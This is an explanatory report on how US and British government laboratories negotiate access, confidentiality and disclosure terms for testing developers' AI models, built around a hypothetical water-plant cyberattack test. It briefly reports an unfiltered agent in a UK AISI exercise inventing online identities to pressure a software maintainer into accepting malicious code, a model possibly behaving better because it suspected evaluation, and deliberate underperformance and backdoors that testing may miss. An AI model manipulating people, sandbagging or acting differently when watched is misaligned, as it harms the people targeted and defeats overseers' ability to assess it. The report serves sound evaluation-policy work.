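# Agreements that let government laboratories test AI developers' models: access, confidentiality and control of findings

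## Who tests whose models, and why an agreement is needed

Government laboratories in the United States and Britain test advanced AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Private companies own most of these models and can generally refuse to hand them over, especially before release. The laboratories therefore work under agreements with developers that set out which model they may use and for how long, what each side must keep secret, who owns the results and who may publish them. Much of the bargaining concerns disclosure, because a finding that a model can attack a power grid helps the grid's defenders but, if detailed enough, also helps attackers.

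### What evaluators need from a developer

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set in training. Some developers publish them. The Chinese company Z.ai published those of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. A month later CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an assessment of the model. CAISI did not need Z.ai's cooperation, since anyone can download the model. Whoever runs such a model can also get round its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests), as NIST (2026) pointed out.

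The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights on computers it controls and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Customers send text and get text back. Everything else stays with the developer, including the power to change the model or the filters around it from one week to the next.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes more than a subscription, though a subscription is enough for some other purposes. The first problem is that an evaluator who waits for the release learns what the model can do only on the day that attackers get it too. Some models are also never released to the public. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

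Then there are the safeguards. If a model declines to plan an attack on a water plant, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable or merely unwilling, and the difference matters a great deal, because attackers keep finding ways to talk models out of their refusals. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. (The opposite mistake is possible too. A test on the stripped version alone overstates what an ordinary customer could get out of the product, so an evaluator who wants to judge the safeguards needs both versions.)

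A subscription's terms of service also commonly forbid customers to bypass the model's safeguards or use it for hacking, which make up most of a test of this kind. An evaluator who did these things without the developer's written permission could lose the account halfway through the experiment.

The last difficulty is trade secrets. To interpret a result, evaluators may want information that customers never see, such as what the training data contained or what the developer's own testers found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists model architecture, training data and the results of simulated attacks among the subjects on which companies in the federal testing scheme may face closer questioning. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret,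 so a developer that answered such questions without a promise of confidentiality could weaken its legal position. Some risk remains even with a promise, because sensitive model details stored on federal computers are a target, as the Congressional Research Service also warned.

### The parties and their powers

CAISI is the developers' main point of contact in the US government. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its staff also compare American models with foreign ones and look for hidden flaws in the foreign models. Its mandate also includes helping industry to write voluntary standards and guarding American technology against "burdensome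 and unnecessary regulation" abroad. CAISI therefore both examines and promotes the same companies, which is relevant to who should control an unwelcome finding.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has a narrower interest in what a model can do to attack and defend computers. President Trump gave it a formal role on June 2, 2026, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring cyber ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which are organisations that get early access mainly to strengthen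 their defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. Its proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres as assessors and leave the final decision with the agencies.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have resources that the other agencies mostly lack, such as nuclear scientists and working replicas of industrial equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed the energy secretary, the NSA's director and others to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The laboratories are also the developers' customers. Anthropic announced in *Lawrence Livermore National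 Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* (2025) that it was opening its model Claude to about 10,000 staff at that laboratory. A laboratory may therefore use a developer's product widely without having the right to test the next version.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, does similar work with a much larger budget. When the American centre made its first agreements with developers in 2024, it planned to collaborate closely with the British institute in suggesting safety improvements to them, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST has since listed joint work by the two bodies among its news. Confidential information that a developer gives one government may therefore be useful to the other, so the agreement should cover whether it can be shared.

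Government testing lets developers learn about flaws before their customers do and draw on specialists who know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company cannot easily find out. At least some developers want more of it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. But developers also want to release on schedule and keep their methods from competitors, which conflicts with the evaluators' wish for time and detail.

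None of the American bodies has a general power to order a developer to hand over a model for testing. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, as is the scheme in the June order, in which Trump expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. He could hardly have imposed either by order alone. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to impose vetting. After the order, a commentary in Just Security, a legal journal, similarly concluded that a compulsory permit would need an existing statute, which Trump did not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The national laboratories also lack the power to demand a model, since the June memorandum tells officials to work with industry but gives them no power over it. The British government likewise founded UK AISI without statutory power to demand a model.

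Some observers think this account of the law is misleading. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, argues that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only. The argument has some merit. The administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and a developer that remembers this may not feel free to decline an invitation to have its models tested. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the episode alongside the order. But the power to halt a product is different from the power to inspect it, and does not settle which version the evaluators receive or what they may do with the results. A reluctant developer needs clear terms as much as a willing one does, and probably more.

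### CAISI's short history

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe AI, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced systems. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). The centre shifted its focus towards national security and renegotiated its existing agreements with developers to fit its new instructions.

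The second renaming had more to do with vocabulary. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September 2026 Trump ordered all departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which AI developers typically use for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. By early November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The "SI systems" on its web page are the commercial AI models it was already testing. The renaming still matters for drafting agreements, because a contract that identifies its party carelessly may soon refer to a body that no longer exists.

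The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then dropped him within days. Accounts differ on how this happened. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else. Chris Fall got the job and resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a department official as saying that Fall's appointment was always temporary and that a successor would follow in the coming weeks. There was still no successor on November 8, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was the centre's acting director.

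CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. It also has no statute of its own, though a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write it into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until it has one, the executive can reshape the centre as it pleases. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will soften the findings, while others expect the connection to bring prominence and perhaps money. By then the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models perform, though it still issues technical guidance.

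A developer cannot easily know who will see its test results. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and the people who sign an agreement may have left before the work is finished.

### A test on a simulated water plant

To help defenders rehearse, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in partnership with Anthropic, used Claude to imitate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. PNNL (2026), which manages the test facility for the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reports that the system, ALOHA, handled an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours. Anthropic's national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, called such work "crucial for understanding the national security implications of increasingly capable AI", in a remark that AFCEA, a defence-technology association, reprinted. Attackers have also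 used Claude. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown group used it in an attempt to take over a water utility in Mexico. The security company Dragos found that the model quickly picked out the industrial equipment on a network it had never seen (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

Suppose a national laboratory wants to find out whether an unreleased model could take control of a water-treatment plant. The laboratory owns a simulated control network, including the controllers that run the pumps and the screens operators use to monitor them. It keeps the layout secret because a model trained on a description of the network might pass the test from memory. The developer owns the model, plans to release it within weeks, and could lend the laboratory a version without safeguards. A plant operator has lent network diagrams and some months of sensor readings, which make the simulation realistic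 but would be equally useful to a real attacker. None of the three can run this test alone, and each could be harmed if another is careless. If the model succeeds, the test will also create a new secret, a working method of attack that may exploit a flaw in a controller used by hundreds of other plants.

Before anyone switches the model on, the agreement has to answer these questions:

1. What kind of agreement is it? A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend and often binds nobody. A cooperative research and development agreement is a contract under federal law, in which the laboratory contributes staff and facilities but no money.
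2. Which version of the model does the developer supply, how far may the evaluators look behind its answers, and when does their access end?
3. How do the parties protect the model, the secret network and the operator's diagrams, and how do they keep an attacking model inside the simulation?
4. Who owns the record of the attack, and may the developer train its next model on it?
5. May the laboratory publish what it found, and can the developer ask for changes or stop the report altogether?
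6. If the government keeps the findings to itself, what can a journalist, a scientist or a member of Congress do about it?
7. Whom may the laboratory warn: the plant operator, the company that makes the faulty controller, the British?
8. What can one party do if another breaks its word or walks away?

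## Choosing the kind of agreement

A government laboratory in the United States can use several kinds of written agreement with a developer. They differ in whether a court would enforce them, which party may pay the other, and how soon testing can begin. The choice also affects who controls the findings, because some agreements carry disclosure rules that the parties cannot remove.

The table compares the five kinds of agreement that matter most for testing models. The speeds are rough estimates because negotiations vary widely and the law sets only the 30-day review period.

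| Instrument | Who signs | Does it bind? | May money pass? | Speed | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | An agency or laboratory, and the developer | Usually not | Normally none | Weeks | General law only, unless a binding promise goes with it |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Whoever will exchange information | Yes, on secrecy alone | No | Days to weeks | Strong for the information it covers |
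| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | A federal laboratory and one or more outside parties | Yes | Only towards the laboratory | Weeks to months, including up to 30 days for agency review | A statutory ban on disclosing the partner's secrets, with optional cover for new results |
| Strategic Partnership Project | The contractor running an Energy Department laboratory, and a paying customer | Yes | The customer pays the full cost | Weeks to months | Contract terms, often generous to the customer |
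| Procurement contract | A government buyer and the developer | Yes | The government pays the developer | Days for a small purchase, months for a large one | Contract terms and federal purchasing rules |

### Memoranda and promises of secrecy

American courts decide whether a document is a binding contract by looking at whether both sides meant to make one and gave something in exchange, whatever the document is called. If one side is the government, they also ask whether the official who signed had authority to commit it. Under a 1947 Supreme Court decision, Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill, anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that an official has promised more than the law allows. CAISI is not a separate legal entity (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department), so a developer's lawyers should check whether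 the signer's office carries authority to commit the government, rather than rely on the centre's name.

Most memoranda avoid these questions by disclaiming legal effect, which leaves the lawyers less to negotiate. A developer can then offer early access without fearing a lawsuit if the launch date moves. This is an advantage when neither side knows what the next model will look like or which tests will suit it. But if the developer later loses interest, the evaluators cannot enforce the agreement.

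Even under a memorandum, the Trade Secrets Act protects the developer's secrets by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. But the act generally does not cover the employees of contractors, and contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. A developer can therefore accept a less protective agreement with CAISI than with a national laboratory.

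A non-disclosure agreement fills that gap. The recipient promises to use certain information only for a stated purpose and not to share it with anyone else, and the owner keeps control of it. Parties often sign one first because they cannot plan a test without exchanging confidential information. The agreement does not oblige the developer to supply a model or the laboratory to test one. A government signatory also cannot promise complete secrecy, because federal agencies remain subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to their records with nine exemptions. Agency employees also keep the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, regardless of what they have signed.

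### When one side pays

The Energy Department lets its laboratories work for outside customers through Strategic Partnership Projects. The contractor that runs the laboratory signs the agreement with the department's approval, and the customer normally pays in advance. The department does not allow work that would put a laboratory in direct competition with private American companies. This may be a difficulty, because a market in model testing already exists. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test Google DeepMind's models. A laboratory would have to offer something these firms lack, such as a working replica of a water plant.

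A more serious objection is that a developer that pays for a test will expect to own the report. That is reasonable when the developer wants private advice about its own model. But when the government wants to know whether the model endangers the water supply, the laboratory should not need the developer's consent to share its findings.

In a procurement contract, the government instead pays the developer for a product or service. Federal rules normally require competition for sizable purchases, so a large one can take most of a year, but the government can specify what it wants and demand delivery. The expansion of Claude at Lawrence Livermore looks like an ordinary purchase, which gives staff roughly what other business customers get. A laboratory could in principle buy access to an unreleased model without safeguards, but developers do not usually sell such access.

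Procurement gives the government a different kind of influence, because it can decline to buy untested models. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support evaluation when agencies procure models for a shared platform called USAi. A memorandum is adequate for that purpose because two federal agencies in a dispute will take it to their superiors and are unlikely to go to court.

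### The law on cooperative research

The CRADA has its own statute, section 3710a of title 15 of the United States Code. Congress passed it in 1986, largely to move inventions from government laboratories into American industry, and much of the text in the government's edition on govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, concerns patents and licences. The general scheme still suits AI model testing well enough, even though a test may produce nothing patentable.

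Under subsection (a), a federal agency may permit the director of a laboratory staffed by its own employees to make these agreements. NIST is such a laboratory, so CAISI can use the statute. The director of a contractor-run laboratory may sign only to the extent that the agency has approved either a "joint work statement", a proposal that describes the project and assigns responsibilities, or, in some cases, an annual plan. Permitted partners include companies, universities, charities, and state and local governments, so an AI developer and a town's water utility could join the same agreement.

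The definition in subsection (d) determines what each side may contribute. The laboratory can provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, with or without reimbursement, but it cannot give funds to an outside party. The partner can provide all of these, as well as money. A laboratory could therefore accept a developer's money to pay the engineers who reset a simulated plant after each attack, but it could not pay the developer for the computing time the attacks use. The developer has to treat that computing bill, which may be considerable in a long test, as its own contribution.

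Another provision lets the laboratory use a partner's money to hire people for the project without counting them against the agency's staffing limits. This would be tempting for a small testing centre, but the developer would then be paying the salaries of the people who examine its model, and a careful agency would want to limit the developer's influence over them.

The definition also limits a CRADA to "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. Most current evaluations should qualify, since working out how to measure a model's abilities is still a research problem. A routine pass-or-fail inspection of every new model would fit the definition less well. The definition excludes procurement contracts, so the parties cannot turn a purchase into a CRADA by renaming it.

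The next step is approval. At a laboratory like NIST, the head of the parent agency may reserve the right to reject or amend an agreement, and the agreement must then allow 30 days for that decision. The rule is stricter for contractor-run laboratories. The contractor must submit the proposed agreement to its agency, along with a joint work statement if the agency requires one, and ordinarily cannot sign until the agency approves both. The agency has 30 days to approve, request specific changes or refuse, and must explain a refusal or a request for changes in writing.

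The 30 days begin when the contractor submits the text, and lawyers may already have worked on it for months by then. The early access that developers may offer under the June executive order also lasts at most 30 days. If a laboratory submitted its agreement on the first of those days and the Energy Department took all the time the statute allows, the access window would close before anyone had run a test. The statute also lets the agency draw up model agreements to make its review routine, and waive the review requirements where it sees fit.

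Some of the statute's smaller provisions matter more for AI than Congress could have expected. Each agency that uses the statute must review its conflict-of-interest rules, including how they cover cases where current or former employees negotiate agreements with the agency. Such cases will be common because people often move between AI companies and the bodies that test them. Laboratory directors must give preference to business units in the United States that agree to manufacture there, and must consider whether a foreign-controlled company's home government offers American laboratories similar opportunities. These requirements could complicate an agreement with a European or Asian developer, but they do not rule one out.

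Each agency must keep a record of all its CRADAs, but the statute does not require it to publish them. Other subsections cover who owns inventions and allow a laboratory to protect new results from disclosure, ordinarily for up to five years. Subsection (f) leaves every agency's other powers intact, so a laboratory that finds the CRADA too slow can use another kind of agreement under those powers.

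### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI has mostly used memoranda of understanding. On August 29, 2024, under its former name, it announced one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. According to NIST, each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release, and for the two sides to study how to measure and reduce risks. Such a framework usually leaves the details of each test to later documents or emails.

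The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. They too cover testing before and after release and joint research, and they also provide for work in classified environments. According to NIST, the drafters left them flexible so that CAISI could respond to rapid changes in the technology. NIST called them only "agreements", which could mean memoranda, CRADAs or something in between.

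CAISI also took account of the administration's AI Action Plan when it renegotiated its earlier partnerships, but NIST did not say when the renegotiation took place. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so at least those two developers were still working under memoranda in May 2026. The three newer agreements are probably memoranda too, but nobody has confirmed this.

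CAISI could have chosen a CRADA for its agreements with developers. In March 2026 it signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that writes software for computing on data that its owners will not hand over. The two are studying how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). CAISI was therefore able and willing to use the statute for a defined piece of research. With the developers, it may have preferred a memorandum because it is faster and looser, or the developers may have refused anything firmer.

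No text of a CAISI testing agreement appears to be public. Outsiders do not know how long any of the five agreements lasts, whether any part of it is binding, how early the developer must supply a model, whether the developer can stop a report, or what changed in the renegotiation. This puts a developer drafting its first agreement at a disadvantage, because it does not know the terms CAISI has already agreed with five competitors.

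The federal scheme for covered frontier models is hardly more open. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A FOIA lawsuit then produced 132 pages of records, nearly all blacked out, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the framework treats existing agreements between CAISI and a developer.

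### The consortium contract

The closest public counterpart to these agreements is the contract NIST wrote for its AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that work with it on measurement and guidelines. When NIST invited applications in November 2023, it said successful applicants would have to sign a consortium CRADA (Federal Register, 2023). The contract dates from that December. NIST has since dropped "safety" from the group's name and extended its work to innovation and adoption. It now lists six task groups. New members still have to sign a CRADA, unless NIST chooses to accept a different agreement.

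Article 7.1 of the contract puts the negotiated agreement above any click-through licence, the standard terms that commonly come with software and that a user accepts by pressing a button. Without this article, NIST and a developer could spend two months agreeing what researchers may do with a model, and then a researcher could log in on the first morning and click "I agree" to the developer's usual terms. Those terms may forbid the test itself. They may also require the user to cover the developer's legal losses, which federal spending law generally forbids an agency to promise without a limit. The researcher probably had no authority to accept these terms for the government, but Article 7.1 avoids the need to argue that point after a dispute has begun.

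Any agreement to test a model should have such a clause, but CAISI's agreements may not. The consortium contract is good evidence of how NIST's lawyers think about a problem and of wording that companies have been willing to sign, but it cannot show what OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to when the stakes were higher. Consortium members contribute expertise, products, data or models to shared work, and joining does not commit them to hand over an unreleased model. They also sign a common text, whereas CAISI made its testing agreements with individual developers and used memoranda for at least two of them.

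### Published memoranda in Britain and Australia

The British government has been somewhat more open. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, published memoranda with three developers: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) in December. All three are expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

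The memoranda contain little about testing. Anthropic's provides for its research collaboration with UK AISI to continue. Under OpenAI's, the parties "may" expand their existing partnership to include a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind's, which runs for 36 months, goes further and offers UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". But it does not define "priority" or specify how long before release the access begins and whether it includes a version without safeguards.

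Much of the remaining text concerns public services, scientific research and economic growth. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, described the December deal as focused on science and clean energy. The British government is courting the same companies whose products it examines. It plainly saw the possible conflict, because the Google DeepMind memorandum provides that taking part will neither help nor hurt the company when it later competes for government business.

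Each memorandum ends with a standard paragraph stating that it is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning that it leaves them unaffected. The Google DeepMind text refers to "existing or future" ones. The parties may therefore also have confidentiality agreements or access contracts. The dates also suggest that the testers do not work from the public memoranda. According to Isaac and Larter, UK AISI had been testing Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, two years before the December memorandum. The day DSIT published that memorandum, the institute and the company also announced a separate research memorandum. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* outlines the research memorandum's contents, including shared access to data and joint publications, but the institute did not publish the text with the announcement.

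Events in 2026 showed how little a voluntary arrangement secures. The Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give UK AISI their new models before release. It later withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report of October 11 cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute could rely only on the developers' goodwill. A developer that wanted to keep sharing its models could have cited a binding contract as a good reason to refuse Washington's request, though that might not have been enough.

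Australia followed the British pattern in its memorandum with Anthropic of April 1, 2026. The Australian Government (2026) describes it as a statement of intent without legal effect, and the parties may make separate arrangements for particular projects. The memorandum mentions technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute but does not promise access to any model. Governments seem willing to publish non-binding memoranda, but the documents that contain the operative terms remain unpublished.

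### The Energy Department's laboratories

The national laboratories have made several deals with developers, and the public generally learns little beyond their purpose. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a project to evaluate how well AI models could help scientists with biological laboratory work. In January 2025 OpenAI announced a wider arrangement to bring its models to the national laboratories, including by running them on a Los Alamos supercomputer. The Energy Department added memoranda with 24 organisations in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI.

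These agreements have different legal consequences even where the announcements sound alike. A memorandum with the department does not by itself commit the contractor that runs a laboratory, and a licence to use a model for research does not include permission to carry out attacks with it. PNNL called its water-plant work with Anthropic a "partnership", a word that could describe any of the five instruments in the table. A laboratory that already has a relationship with a developer should check which contract governs it before assuming that the contract covers a new test.

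### The choice for the water-plant test

For the simulated water plant, the laboratory and the developer each need a binding promise of secrecy from the other. The model will probably run on the developer's computers, so every command it sends to the simulated network and every reply it receives would pass through them. Someone could use these messages to reconstruct much of the layout that the laboratory wants to keep secret. A non-binding memorandum is too weak to prevent this. A non-disclosure agreement would protect the layout but would not oblige the developer to keep the model available until the test was finished.

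A Strategic Partnership Project would make the developer the laboratory's customer, with the drawbacks already described. A procurement contract would be slow, and the government would pay for something the developer has its own reasons to provide. The remaining option is the CRADA, under which the laboratory contributes its engineers and the simulation, and the developer contributes the model and the computing time. No federal payment is required, and the developer can share the laboratory's costs if both parties agree.

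The laboratory could instead join a test that CAISI is already running. If the developer has an agreement with CAISI, the laboratory's researchers might start within days. But those researchers work for a contractor, and the promises in CAISI's agreement may not cover them or the laboratory's secrets. The laboratory should ask CAISI and the developer to show it the relevant terms. If the terms cover contractors and outside facilities, this route is better for a first test because it avoids the Energy Department's review.

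Otherwise the laboratory should have the developer sign a non-disclosure agreement at once, so that planning for the test can begin while the lawyers work on the CRADA. The lawyers should start from a template that the department has already approved, and ask for a waiver or a quick review. It would be sensible for the CRADA to cover a series of models, with a short annex for each, so that the next test does not have to wait for a new contract. The CRADA should also include a clause like article 7.1.

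If the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is not ready a few weeks before the model's release, the parties could run a smaller test under the non-disclosure agreement and a signed letter in which the developer names the model, permits the attacks and gives the dates of access. The simulation for that test should leave out the operator's diagrams.

The plant operator could join the CRADA, but a separate non-disclosure agreement with the laboratory is probably better. Public bodies own many American water utilities, and state open-records laws may apply to their documents, which would worry a developer asked to share details of an unreleased model. The operator doesn't need those details. The CRADA would have to state that the laboratory cannot pass the diagrams to the developer by any route, including in the model's instructions. But an operator that stays out of the CRADA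 gives up its best chance to negotiate what the report reveals about its plant, so it should get the laboratory to promise limits on those disclosures before lending the diagrams.

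## Settling which model is tested, how deeply and for how long

The annex that adds a model to the water-plant CRADA may be only a page long, but it largely determines what the test can show. It has to cover the model version, the depth of access, the dates, the safeguards, the usage limits and the developer's help. A weak term more often leaves the evaluators unable to tell which of several possible causes produced a failure than stops the test altogether.

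### The version

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and one product name may cover several of them. An annex that named only "Claude Mythos Preview", which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, would have covered two checkpoints that performed differently in tests by UK AISI. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records that the first checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The institute then received a newer checkpoint, which completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

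Epoch AI, a research group, also distinguishes an early internal version from a much stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to its early-access partners. If UK AISI's first checkpoint was the early version, as seems likely, the institute's first published result understated the capability of the model those partners already had.

The annex should therefore identify the exact checkpoint, along with the standing instructions and settings the developer applies to it. The developer can freeze the evaluators' copy for the length of the test. It will not freeze its product for a month, and it shouldn't have to, since it spends those weeks fixing faults, some of which the evaluators may have found. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a model may change so much within 20 business days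 that the tested version is too different from the one released. The agreement should require the developer to tell the laboratory about a newer version and give the laboratory the right to a short retest. Otherwise, the laboratory can report what a model could do in the first week but not whether the product on sale can do it.

### Safeguards on, reduced or removed

Safeguards include both refusal training and separate filters, so "safeguards off" could mean that the developer has removed either or both. A model without filters will still refuse some requests if its refusal training is intact. The annex should list each safeguard and state whether it is on or off in each part of the test.

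According to NIST, some of the models that CAISI receives have safeguards that the developer has reduced but not removed. If such a model takes over the water plant, the laboratory knows that the model is capable of it, but if the model fails, the laboratory cannot tell whether it lacked the ability or its remaining safeguards stopped it.

Government testers have sometimes been given more than the version customers use, so that they can judge the safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their filters, along with details of known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign. Without the scores, evaluators can tell that a filter blocked a request but not how close the request came to getting through.

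A model is more dangerous to test without its filters. In one UK AISI exercise, an agent with internet access and without the developer's filters tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It invented online identities to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. The developer should hand over the unfiltered version only after the parties have agreed how to contain it.

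### Looking behind the answers

The most limited form of access, called black-box, lets evaluators send text to a model and read its replies. This is enough to prove that a model can do something, because evaluators can see it do so without inspecting its weights. But Charnock and colleagues point out that no practical amount of questioning covers all the inputs a model might receive, so results depend heavily on the evaluators' skill at drawing out its abilities. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

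The most useful addition is probably the model's visible reasoning, which many models write out before they answer. Developers often withhold the raw text from customers. With it, an evaluator can see whether the model gave up on the plant because it misread an error message, decided to refuse or suspected a test. Apollo Research raised that last possibility about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception might have reflected its awareness that it was being evaluated. The written reasoning may not match everything that happens inside the model, so an innocent-looking transcript is weak evidence, though still much better than none.

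According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators have rarely, if ever, received visible reasoning, training data or even basic documentation. This seems slightly too pessimistic about visible reasoning, since Charnock and colleagues, writing in the same month, cite recent evaluations that included it. A laboratory can cite those evaluations as precedents when it asks for the same access.

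Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the evaluators choose. It can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model could do. Without it, the laboratory cannot say much about what an attacker could do by stealing the model and retraining it. Fine-tuning is most justified when the developer plans to offer it to customers, because they could bring out the same abilities.

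Some interfaces also return the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Evaluators can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. They would help less with the water plant, where an attack consists of many commands and each depends on how the network responds to the last. Developers have a reason to withhold the probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

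Full, or white-box, access includes the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers with this access can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, which black-box testing may miss. The evidence for its value comes from openly published models, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Evaluators don't need their own copy of the weights, because they can run approved tools on the developer's servers or work at its offices.

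The developer's most useful unpublished information for the water-plant test would be whether the training data included manuals for the plant's controllers and what the developer's own attack tests found. A developer that refuses to share its test reports may at least agree to give a yes-or-no statement about them. OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A developer can give such a statement easily, but the recipient cannot check it.

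Charnock and colleagues group these forms of access into three levels. The lowest already includes visible reasoning, a version without refusal training and the ability to switch filters off. The second adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses, which they think developers could provide today. The water-plant laboratory should ask for everything in the lowest level, plus the filters' responses. It could give up access to the weights in a negotiation without losing much, as long as it acknowledges in its report that it might have failed to notice a model hiding its abilities.

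### Usage limits and engineering help

Developers measure use in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A cap on tokens can change a test's result. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that raising the allowance from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no extra skill. The institute gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt and expected it to do better with more.

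If the developer allows the water-plant laboratory only 10 million tokens per attempt, the laboratory will learn what a hurried or poorly funded attacker could do, but not what a patient one could. The annex should set both the total token allowance and the speed at which the laboratory can use it, because evaluators can use up the access window waiting on a limit on requests per minute.

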